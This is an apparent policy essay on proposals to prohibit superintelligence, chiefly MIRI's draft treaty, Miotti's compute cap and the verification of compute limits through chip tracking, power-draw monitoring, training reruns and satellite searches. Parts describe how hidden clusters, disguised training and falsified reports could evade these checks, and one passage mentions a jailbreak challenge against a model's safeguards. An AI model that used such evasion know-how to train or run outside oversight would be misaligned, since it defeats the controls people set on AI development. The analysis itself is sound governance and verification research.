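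The weakness of this plan is that an extension requires the parties' agreement, so a state that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait for the deadline. Under the Statement, the ban would instead continue until someone shows that both conditions hold. Supporters of a ban have good reason to prefer that, since they think a mistaken restart would be irreversible. But it would also make states more reluctant to sign, so Finke's time limit may be needed to get them to join.

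### Applying the tests to the Statement

Scientific consensus would score fairly well for accuracy as a condition for lifting the ban, because it concerns safety directly. It would score worse for verifiability, because the Statement doesn't specify who counts as a scientist or how broad the consensus must be. If "broad" meant 90% of a panel, just over 10% of its members could keep the ban in place indefinitely, whatever the evidence. If it meant 60%, developers might need to persuade only their own employees and sympathetic colleagues. States would also give up some sovereignty by letting a panel decide, and they might weigh unemployment or military risk differently from its members.

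A panel could answer narrower questions, such as whether a system resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a developer's test in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours and none succeeded on all ten test cases. In a later public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A panel relying on the first result would have lifted the ban too early. Other possible conditions for lifting the ban include a mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements, or a full account of the concepts it uses to produce its answers. Both would be stricter, but many developers consider such proofs out of reach.

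The main purpose of requiring public buy-in would be to give the public a say in a decision that affects everyone, even if experts were satisfied. It would be a poor test of safety, because people can support a dangerous system or reject a safe one. The Statement doesn't specify whether buy-in from the public of one country is enough, and Finke notes that data on opinion is sparse in most countries. A citizens' assembly could measure consent without relying on the wording of a poll. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes one that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both developers and national governments. Its members would have time to hear about the drawbacks, but governments would still have to agree to follow its decision.

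Any law based on the call to prohibit superintelligence would have to specify the body that decides, the majority it needs and how a state can leave. The call is only one sentence long and can't settle these details. Mowshowitz thinks it did not need to, because its aim was to make opposition to superintelligence common knowledge.

### Who would enforce it, and other objections

Someone would also have to decide what counts as superintelligence and punish those who build it. A reader's comment on the online magazine Persuasion objects that attempts to eliminate ultimate power often recreate it elsewhere. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, also warns against giving governments control of AI. It cites the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain threat" after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance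 or autonomous weapons. An authority with power over every large computer could commit much worse abuses.

Advocates reply that superintelligence would itself concentrate power, either in a few companies or in the AI. Aguirre adds that few companies make the specialised chips, so inspectors could watch the supply chain and leave ordinary computer users alone. MIRI's draft would divide authority among the states on a council, with one vote each. These are reasonable answers to the fear of constant surveillance, but they deal less well with the fear that the ban would become permanent. An agency that exists to enforce a ban has a reason to find that the conditions for ending it have not been met. Finke's plan reduces this danger by letting the organisation only propose the conditions, which need the states' approval.

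A strict ban might also push development underground. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made this argument in an October lecture, comparing direct regulation with the war on drugs, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. He prefers agreements and incentives, though he fears the loss of human primacy as much as many campaigners do. He also told Wiblin in an interview that democratic government is meant to react to the public, even though he thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years. Reacting works for harms that a society can survive and correct, but supporters of a ban think society might not survive the first failure of a superintelligence.

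Others doubt the danger itself. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it, for example by designing vaccines against engineered viruses. Campaigners answer that they would keep AI for medicine and science. That answer is more convincing from ControlAI than from MIRI. MIRI's cap is below what some existing models needed, although its draft allows exemptions for medical technology. OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but it also wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which is close to the Statement's second condition.

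TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that critics of FLI also say a prohibition would slow innovation and help China. Miotti accepts that an American ban alone would not be enough. He wants the United States and its allies to combine it with a policy of preventing and deterring the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world.

### Why supporters of a ban disagree about pacing

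When Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed pacing in September, Miotti wrote that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Aguirre welcomed the calls but thought they needed to be backed by enforceable rules. Their disagreement depends partly on whether time makes superintelligence safer. Suppose, for illustration, that building it now carried a 50% risk of catastrophe and that research halved the risk every five years. A two-year delay would reduce the risk to 38%, and a twelve-year delay to about 9%. If research made no progress, the risk would stay at 50% however long the delay.

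Miotti's view is close to the second case. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, he argued that capabilities are growing far faster than the ability to control them and that no technical solution is in sight. Someone who expects steady progress has more reason to welcome a delay, but in this example a two-year delay would still leave a risk that few people would accept.

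Pacing development might weaken the alarm that followed the summer's incidents and leave developers in charge of the schedule. It might equally make a ban easier to imagine. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, urged the industry to question whether superintelligence was inevitable, and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for both a pause and a ban, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A campaigner for a ban could consistently support embedded evaluators and work on verification, which a ban would need anyway, while opposing any law that lets development resume just because a waiting period has ended.

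## The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues at MIRI tried to work out what governments would have to sign to establish one. Their draft treaty, dated November 2025, has fifteen articles covering training, chips, research, inspection and withdrawal. They describe its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise, and they expect governments to split its contents among several treaties.

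The first article forbids members to develop superintelligence or to permit activities that materially advance towards it. Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research just by being run. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to police how people use models as well as how they train them. Scher and colleagues admit that under the agreement the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money.

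Scher and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare for a halt lasting decades, even if a shorter one turns out to be enough. Some researchers think a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues answer that the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem, or might not be trustworthy enough to work on it. A more capable system would have a better chance of solving it but would be more dangerous to build.

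### Who would be in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus. At first, its only members would be the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, propose changes to the technical rules and coordinate inspections, but either country could veto its decisions. Other states could join the agreement, but they would have no vote unless the council gave them a seat. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

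Other states would have a reason to join, because normally only members could buy AI chips or own large numbers of them. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, is a special case because of its disputed status. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

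The version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It website spreads power more widely. All member states would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, and would elect ten of the council's fifteen members. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would hold the other five seats. Most decisions would need only a majority, so other states could outvote the United States and China even if those two voted together. That would be fairer to the rest of the world, but neither power seems likely to accept it. The paper's version is more realistic, though it would let each of them block an inspection of its own territory.

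### The limits on training and chips

The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

**The main limits**

| What a developer does or owns | Rule |
|---|---|
| A training run below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
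| A run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| A cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. Many of these are free to download, so governments could not recall them. The draft lets people keep using them but limits how much anyone can improve them. It counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) as training, which closes one of the gaps in OpenAI's proposed perplexity ceiling.

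The limit on clusters makes the limits on training harder to break. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their maximum speed in a low-precision format, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore train a small model easily but could not break the ban quickly.

The draft treaty would leave much AI activity legal. Companies could keep ownership of their chips and continue running their existing models, including current versions of ChatGPT. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track the chips. The draft also encourages AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and self-driving cars.

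### Three projects under the rules

Suppose a hospital uses eight H100s to train a model that finds tumours in scans. The run takes 10²⁰ FLOP, or about three and a half hours at the assumed chip speed, and needs no permission. The hospital could train continuously for two weeks before reaching 10²² FLOP. It could also adapt a large existing model to its own records, because only the new training would count. But if it put two more eight-chip servers in the same building, it would have to declare the 24-chip cluster and accept monitoring, and might have to move the chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

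Suppose a start-up plans a general language model that needs 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just below the level the draft bans. Sixteen chips would take almost 22 months, so it rents 1,000 in a declared data centre, where the training could finish in under 11 days. Before training starts, the start-up must estimate the FLOP and let the technical body's staff examine all its code and training data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing. Either can refuse, and the draft doesn't require a reason. The start-up can use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

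A Chinese or American official could thus stop a company in the other country from training a modest model. Each government would have some reason to be fair, since the other could retaliate, but a trade dispute could halt all such training. The website version is more lenient, because a training run could go ahead if the agency neither answered nor asked for more time within 30 days.

The draft's limits apply to each training run, and it has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. A developer could propose ten further training runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each, for a total of nine times the limit on improving an existing model. Inspectors could refuse, since each run would need their approval. But runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval, so negotiators would have to add a limit on the total across runs.

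Suppose a frontier developer plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's threshold of 10²⁴ for banned training. California's law would allow the run if the developer published a safety framework and followed it, but under the draft, inspectors could not approve it. The technical body can exempt activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, subject to a veto by either government, but the agreement exists to prevent general-purpose frontier models. With 100,000 H100s, the developer would pass the threshold in less than three hours. It would then be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever its real aim, and other members could respond with measures that include force as a last resort. The developer could still sell its latest model and, with the inspectors' approval, train that model further with a thousandth of the FLOP it had planned to use.

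### Restrictions on research

A cap on computing power restricts AI only until researchers learn to produce the same abilities with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below a single chip within three years to keep restricting the same abilities. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. An entirely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

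The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to train across scattered chips or otherwise evade the limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would sort this work into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a banned one. Members would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, teach or publish it. To help check compliance, officials would interview people who used to work in these fields and keep track of their jobs. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the wider field's main conferences.

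The obvious objection is that a ban on teaching and publishing restricts ideas as well as machines. The paper concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". It cites American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret by default, even when a private citizen produces it. Whether this is compatible with free speech is still unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the principle of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The paper also cites American export rules, which held back private work on cryptography until 1996. That precedent also counts against restricting research, because encryption has since become essential to ordinary banking and shopping.

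The authors find a gentler example in the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out some dangerous genetic experiments. But those scientists set their own limits, whereas under the draft treaty governments would punish people who broke the rules. In a footnote, the authors suggest that states might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Money might persuade more people than punishment. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre kept Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work, and the authors think that unemployed AI researchers could need similar help.

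It would also be hard to define which research to restrict. The draft defines it by what the research would make possible, which a scientist may not know until the work is finished. For example, an engineer who finds a way to train a warehouse robot with half the data is doing applied work that the draft encourages, but the method could fall under the ban if it also halves the cost of training a general model. The draft provides a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, but the engineer might not realise they had made one.

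The same problem is more awkward for alignment research, because the halt is meant to give people time for it. The article on research does not exempt it by name, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes the model more useful too. Researchers could ask the technical body to clarify or change a boundary, but only a state could open a formal dispute. A strict official could therefore block some of the work that might eventually allow the ban to be lifted, while a lenient one could let a company pursue general AI as "scientific discovery", which the draft lists as a permitted application.

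Even so, Scher and colleagues have a strong argument that some restriction on research is necessary. They consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, but if research continued freely, governments would have to keep lowering the cap until it required such monitoring. Restricting the work of several thousand specialists would intrude on far fewer people, but only if the restrictions stayed narrow, and the draft lets officials widen them.

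### Changing the agreement and leaving it

The head of the technical body could change the caps at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could amend the agreement itself by consensus. Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not block anything. At the start, the United States and China could therefore rewrite the rules for everyone else.

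If the two governments disagreed, the rules would stay as they were. Scher and colleagues value this as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it would also make them harder to tighten. If better methods made models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous, for example, either government could block a lower cap, and the existing one would give less protection than before.

The agreement has no end date. The suggested conditions for lifting it are a years-long record of alignment researchers solving the problems they face, an established consensus that their methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Either government could keep the ban in force by withholding consent to lifting it, whereas the five-year agreement Finke recommends could lapse if the parties failed to agree.

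A member could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, wording taken from earlier arms treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to surrender or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The other members could still act against it if it later pursued superintelligence. These conditions are meant to stop a state from joining, building up its chip industry and then leaving to race for superintelligence.

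Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for these exit terms. A state that had decided to race would be unlikely to hand over its chips first, and they acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As a stronger measure, they suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres to permanently disable the chips. Strict exit terms would also discourage states from joining, since a parliament asked to ratify the agreement would know that the country could lose most of its AI industry if it left.

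### A compute cap alone, or a shared project

An earlier draft, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, asked for much less. It also set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹, but it has no article restricting research. States would instead meet in Geneva at least once a year and lower the limits as methods improved. Scientists would remain free, but the cap would move towards covering ordinary computers, which MIRI's research restrictions are meant to avoid. ControlAI, the group Miotti leads, now asks for a narrower ban.

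Miotti's draft is stricter in one respect, because it would ban possessing and using any system above the cap as well as developing one. Read literally, this would require governments to remove models such as DeepSeek-R1 from the computers of everyone who has downloaded them. MIRI's approach of freezing existing models is much easier to enforce.

Miotti also leaves most enforcement for later. States would report their own large concentrations of chips, then negotiate over independent investigators and an international agency. The treaty would take effect 60 days after two states had ratified it, and they need not be the United States and China. A member could leave with six months' notice and would not have to give up its chips. This treaty would be easier to sign than MIRI's, but a government that feared cheating would have little reason to rely on it.

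Besides inspecting, Miotti's agency would eventually do its own research on very powerful AI. It could lift the cap if it found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. His treaty draws on a 2023 proposal he wrote with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis for a Multinational AGI Consortium, an international body that could oversee a moratorium and share the benefits of safe AI. In the fullest form of joint control, a single international project would do all frontier development, and its members would stop doing it elsewhere.

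A shared project would remove the reason to race without giving up on advanced AI, and would let safety researchers study stronger models than MIRI's cap allows. Scher and colleagues object that nobody yet knows how to align such systems, so moving the work to an international body would not make it safe. But they include a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending their ban, so they disagree with its supporters mainly about when it should begin.

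**What each design assumes**

| | Miotti's compute cap | MIRI's draft | A joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Banned | Banned | Only inside the shared project |
| Existing models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Legal to use, with limits on further training | Depends on the terms |
| Research | Unrestricted | Restricted | Continues inside the project |
| Who checks | States report on themselves until an agency exists | The United States, China and a technical body | The members, who must also look for secret rivals |
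| Trust required | That others will report honestly | That rivals will not abuse their access and vetoes | That members can share control of a very powerful system |

MIRI's draft relies least on promises, because the United States and China would each run its own inspections and receive everything the technical body learned. They would still have to trust each other not to exploit what they saw of each other's code and data, and the rest of the world would have to trust both. A joint project would require even more trust, because its members would be building the system they feared, and any member that left could take the knowledge with it.

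### Whether the plan would still work

Scher and colleagues claimed in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", though advances in AI could weaken it. The version they published in conference proceedings in July 2026 repeats the claim. Much of the evidence for it dates from the summer of 2025, when it was reasonable to think that existing models could not advance AI research much just by running.

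That assumption is much weaker now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and an agreement signed today would leave such models in use. The research ban would still apply to anyone who used them to find better training methods, but inspectors would have to distinguish that work from ordinary programming. The authors hoped to avoid this more invasive kind of control by acting early.

The chip limits would still help, because AI systems that invent new training methods need computing power to test them. A state could also adapt Amodei's waiting period and ban the use of the strongest existing models for AI research altogether. A treaty negotiated in 2027 would need detailed rules on how existing models may be used, which the 2025 draft only outlines.

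An undeclared cluster could break the limit on further training of existing models sooner than the limit on training new ones. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for new models, but only 73 days to reach 10²³, the limit for further training. A group with half a million dollars' worth of chips could therefore download a strong open model and train it past the legal limit in that time. Scher and colleagues already consider that the cluster limit might have to drop to eight chips, which would double the time to about five months.

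The treaty's proponents are plainly right that the political will is missing. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger, since even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than regulators accept from nuclear power. But leaders could follow this argument and still refuse to sign, either because they thought the chance was tiny or because they expected the other side to cheat. More information about the risk would change the minds of the first group only if it were convincing, and it would not reassure those worried about cheating.

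Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route, which they present as a possibility, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and elections. They would then notify each other of large training runs and exchange confidential reports every year before negotiating the caps. Each step would make the next easier to accept, but development would continue in the meantime. If the early stages took several years, models might be too capable for the 2025 limits to contain by the time the two governments were willing to sign.

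## How compliance with a compute cap would be checked

Nobody can tell from outside how many FLOP went into a model. An inspector has to work it out from how many chips a developer has, how fast they run and for how long. Under a treaty like MIRI's draft, inspectors would count the chips that factories make, find out where they are, establish what they are running and search for any that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for such agreements and concluded that the search for undeclared chips would be the first of these checks to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.)

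### How small a hidden cluster could be

An H100 running at about 40% of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the draft's ban begins. A thousand chips would take about 29 days, a hundred would take 289 days, and 16 would take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips because they assume less precise arithmetic, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast.

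Better training methods shorten these times. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the same capability needs a ninth of the computation after two years, and 100 chips take 32 days. That rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If it halved every 4.5 months, efficiency would improve about 6.3-fold a year, or 40-fold in two years, and 100 chips would then take a week.

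Restrictions on research could slow improvements in efficiency. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes that efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under the draft treaty, because the treaty's research ban would be only partly effective.

**Time to match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today**

| Undeclared chips | Today | In two years, at 1.5 times a year | In two years, at 3 times a year | In two years, at 6.3 times a year |
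|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 13 days | 3 days | 17 hours |
| 100 | 289 days | 129 days | 32 days | 7 days |
| 16 | 5 years | 2.2 years | 201 days | 45 days |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, governments would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²³ after two years to keep capability at today's level. At the fastest rate, they would have to lower it to 2.5 × 10²². In a little over four years at the threefold rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, which the draft lets anyone carry out without reporting, would produce a model as capable as one from a run that the draft bans today.

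The cap might erode more slowly than this, because efficiency gains seem to depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that very small runs, of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, may have become only 20 times more efficient in a decade, compared with a common estimate of 22,000 times for language models in general. Limiting run size could therefore deny developers some of the benefit of new methods. But a run at the cap is a hundred million times larger than those small runs, so the effect is probably much weaker at that size. The same paper attributes most of the measured progress to a single change, the move to the transformer, which supports MIRI's concern about sudden jumps.

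### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record every AI chip as it left the production line. They could also compare output with deliveries of memory, since a factory that hid chips would have to account for the missing memory.

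Koopmanschap and Barten think this tracking would remain feasible even if the cap became much lower. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, and in the worst case governments could stop production altogether. The records would list each customer's purchases, including those of armed forces, but would contain nothing about the models customers trained.

Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest but would fail to account for around a million.

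Export controls have shown how chips go missing. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. It also reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain over two million chips from TSMC. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling controlled H100s, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. A treaty that included China should track chips better because the Chinese government would be helping to look for them, but it would still have to account for those already smuggled.

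### Locating them

A sales record shows where a chip was sent, but its owner may have moved it since. One way to check its current location is to have a trusted server send it a request that only that chip can answer, then time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. Repeating the test from several servers can narrow down the location.

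*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated chip tracking on H100s. Reuters found that Google already tracked the chips in its own data centres, though few others used the technology at the time. Nvidia has since developed a version, which some members of Congress want to make compulsory for exported chips.

A chip's approximate location reveals little about the work it does, though it could expose a military site. Trust in the manufacturer is the greater difficulty. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, by Nellis and Martina, reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contain hidden ways for the United States to bypass their security. Nvidia denies that they do, but China would have reason to worry about any feature that made the chips send information to a server abroad.

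The timing check also fails if the owner disconnects the chip or never installs the software. If many chips stopped replying at once, that would be a warning, but a few could be broken or in storage. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to find chips in person and governments to gather them in declared data centres. They insist on including old chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

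### Establishing what the chips are running

An inspector in a data centre can match the chips' serial numbers to a register, but that doesn't establish what the chips are computing. It is easiest to verify that they are switched off, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching them off as the fallback wherever other checks leave doubt. This is expensive because the chips then do nothing useful. If the chips are to keep running, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference, which is the running of a finished model.

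Researchers published three working prototypes in 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They collected the readings during 1,404 runs. The readings contain no code, data or weights, so companies would reveal little by sharing them. But the operator's software passes them on, so the method works only if future hardware can prevent tampering. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 31 in every 1,000 jobs that were not training, and inspectors would have to investigate these too.

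An inspector can monitor a chip without relying on the operator's software by clamping a sensor around its power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested this on one H200 chip running 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, the short phase of each step in which the chip adjusts the model's weights and draws less power. The four methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. At those speeds, a run that would otherwise take 100 chips 289 days would take between 13 months and more than two and a half years.

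Both prototypes learn to recognize training from examples, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded the supply current of one H200 during permitted work and flagged everything else. The idea comes from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

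**Results of the three prototypes**

| Prototype | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguise | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% accuracy | Readings that nobody can falsify |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | Caught 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra test | Physical access to each chip |
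| Kimpson | One H200 | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of training | At least 99.9% | An honest recording of permitted work |

Kimpson's results are the best, but his recording of permitted work is a weak point. If the recording leaves out a permitted task, constant alarms make the omission obvious. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may classify training as normal and later miss it with no sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to control the chips closely during the recording, and some later tests with known training runs would not reveal the problem.

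Scale is another difficulty. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One event is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held across 1,000 chips, inspectors would face about 114 false alarms an hour. Kimpson's model was also tiny by commercial standards, and the test covered only three kinds of permitted activity, far fewer than a commercial data centre runs. The sensor could also expose confidential information, because other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design. Anthropic withholds such design information even from METR's embedded team.

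### Measuring how much computation took place

Recognising training doesn't establish how much of it there was. A power meter might help, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide the total energy *E* into three parts:

*E* = *r*₁*C*₁ + *r*₂*C*₂ + *E*₀

Here *C*₁ is the number of declared operations, *C*₂ the number of hidden ones, *r*₁ and *r*₂ the average energy per operation of each kind, and *E*₀ the energy for everything else, such as idling. The inspector can measure only *E*. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, the energy per declared operation varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules within a single number format. The inspector can't rule out the higher figure, so an operator whose declared work uses less energy could use the difference for hidden work.

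If inspectors had only a power meter, the upper limit on hidden work would be 1.16 times everything the machine could do in the declared format over the same period. The limit exceeds 1 because hidden work might use a faster format. The researchers constructed a schedule that could actually hide 0.41 times that capacity, so a power meter alone is a poor check. If inspectors could also rerun declared work and impose further restrictions, the limit would fall to 0.059.

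At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, and even 5.9% of that is more than seven times the draft's cap. For 1,000 chips, 5.9% would be below the cap. The measurements come from individual A100s and may not carry over to whole data centres, but they suggest that a very low cap would be hardest to verify at the sites that do the most legitimate work.

### Rerunning samples of declared training

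Inspectors can also check a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of the run. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data. An inspector picks a stretch between two consecutive copies at random, reruns it and checks that the result matches the later copy. If the developer has falsified 1% of the stretches, an inspector who reruns 300 has a 95% chance of picking at least one of those (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the run has 10,000 stretches, this takes 3% of the original computation.

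This check covers only training that the developer has declared. To rule out undeclared training on the same chips, inspectors would have to show that the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips did, which again requires measuring something such as power use.

Rerunning also exposes a company's most valuable secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, suggests rerunning the work on small clusters that both sides have vetted and can physically secure. The cluster could then report whether the results match without releasing the code, data or weights. Researchers still need to develop tests that detect code and data designed to pass the check dishonestly.

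### Monitoring links and building checks into chips

Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that would copy this traffic and compare it with what the operator declared. Inspectors could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need redesigned equipment beside the chips.

A simpler option is to limit the links between small groups of chips, so that each group can be used to answer users' questions but can't exchange data fast enough to train with other groups. This becomes less effective as researchers find ways to train with less communication, which is why Rahman considers limits on internet connections weak. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests controlling the connections inside each server and the speed of the chips' memory, which may offer more precise control.

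The most detailed evidence would come from the chips, which could log their activity and prove which software they had run. Some of the security features this requires are already common because companies use them against hackers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes ways for a chip to confirm particular facts about a job without revealing the customer's code or data. But a government that wants to cheat has far more time with the chip and far more resources than an ordinary hacker. Both sides would also have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and might have to replace millions of older chips. The broadest such scheme, FlexHEG, is still at an early design stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

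### Looking for undeclared chips

All these checks apply to chips that inspectors have found. Satellites can find the largest undeclared sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

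In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, but those data centres weren't hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state tried to conceal sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, nobody could rule out their existence, though sites near the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

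Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also use power day and night. At a tenth of a megawatt, enough for 100 chips, 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres and millions of other businesses worldwide have similar consumption. Inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, which a cheating government could block.

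A low cap would be hard to verify even after a very successful search. If inspectors found 99.9% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, about 20,000 would remain unaccounted for, enough for 200 clusters of 100. Most of the missing chips might be broken or forgotten in warehouses, but the inspectors would have no way to know.

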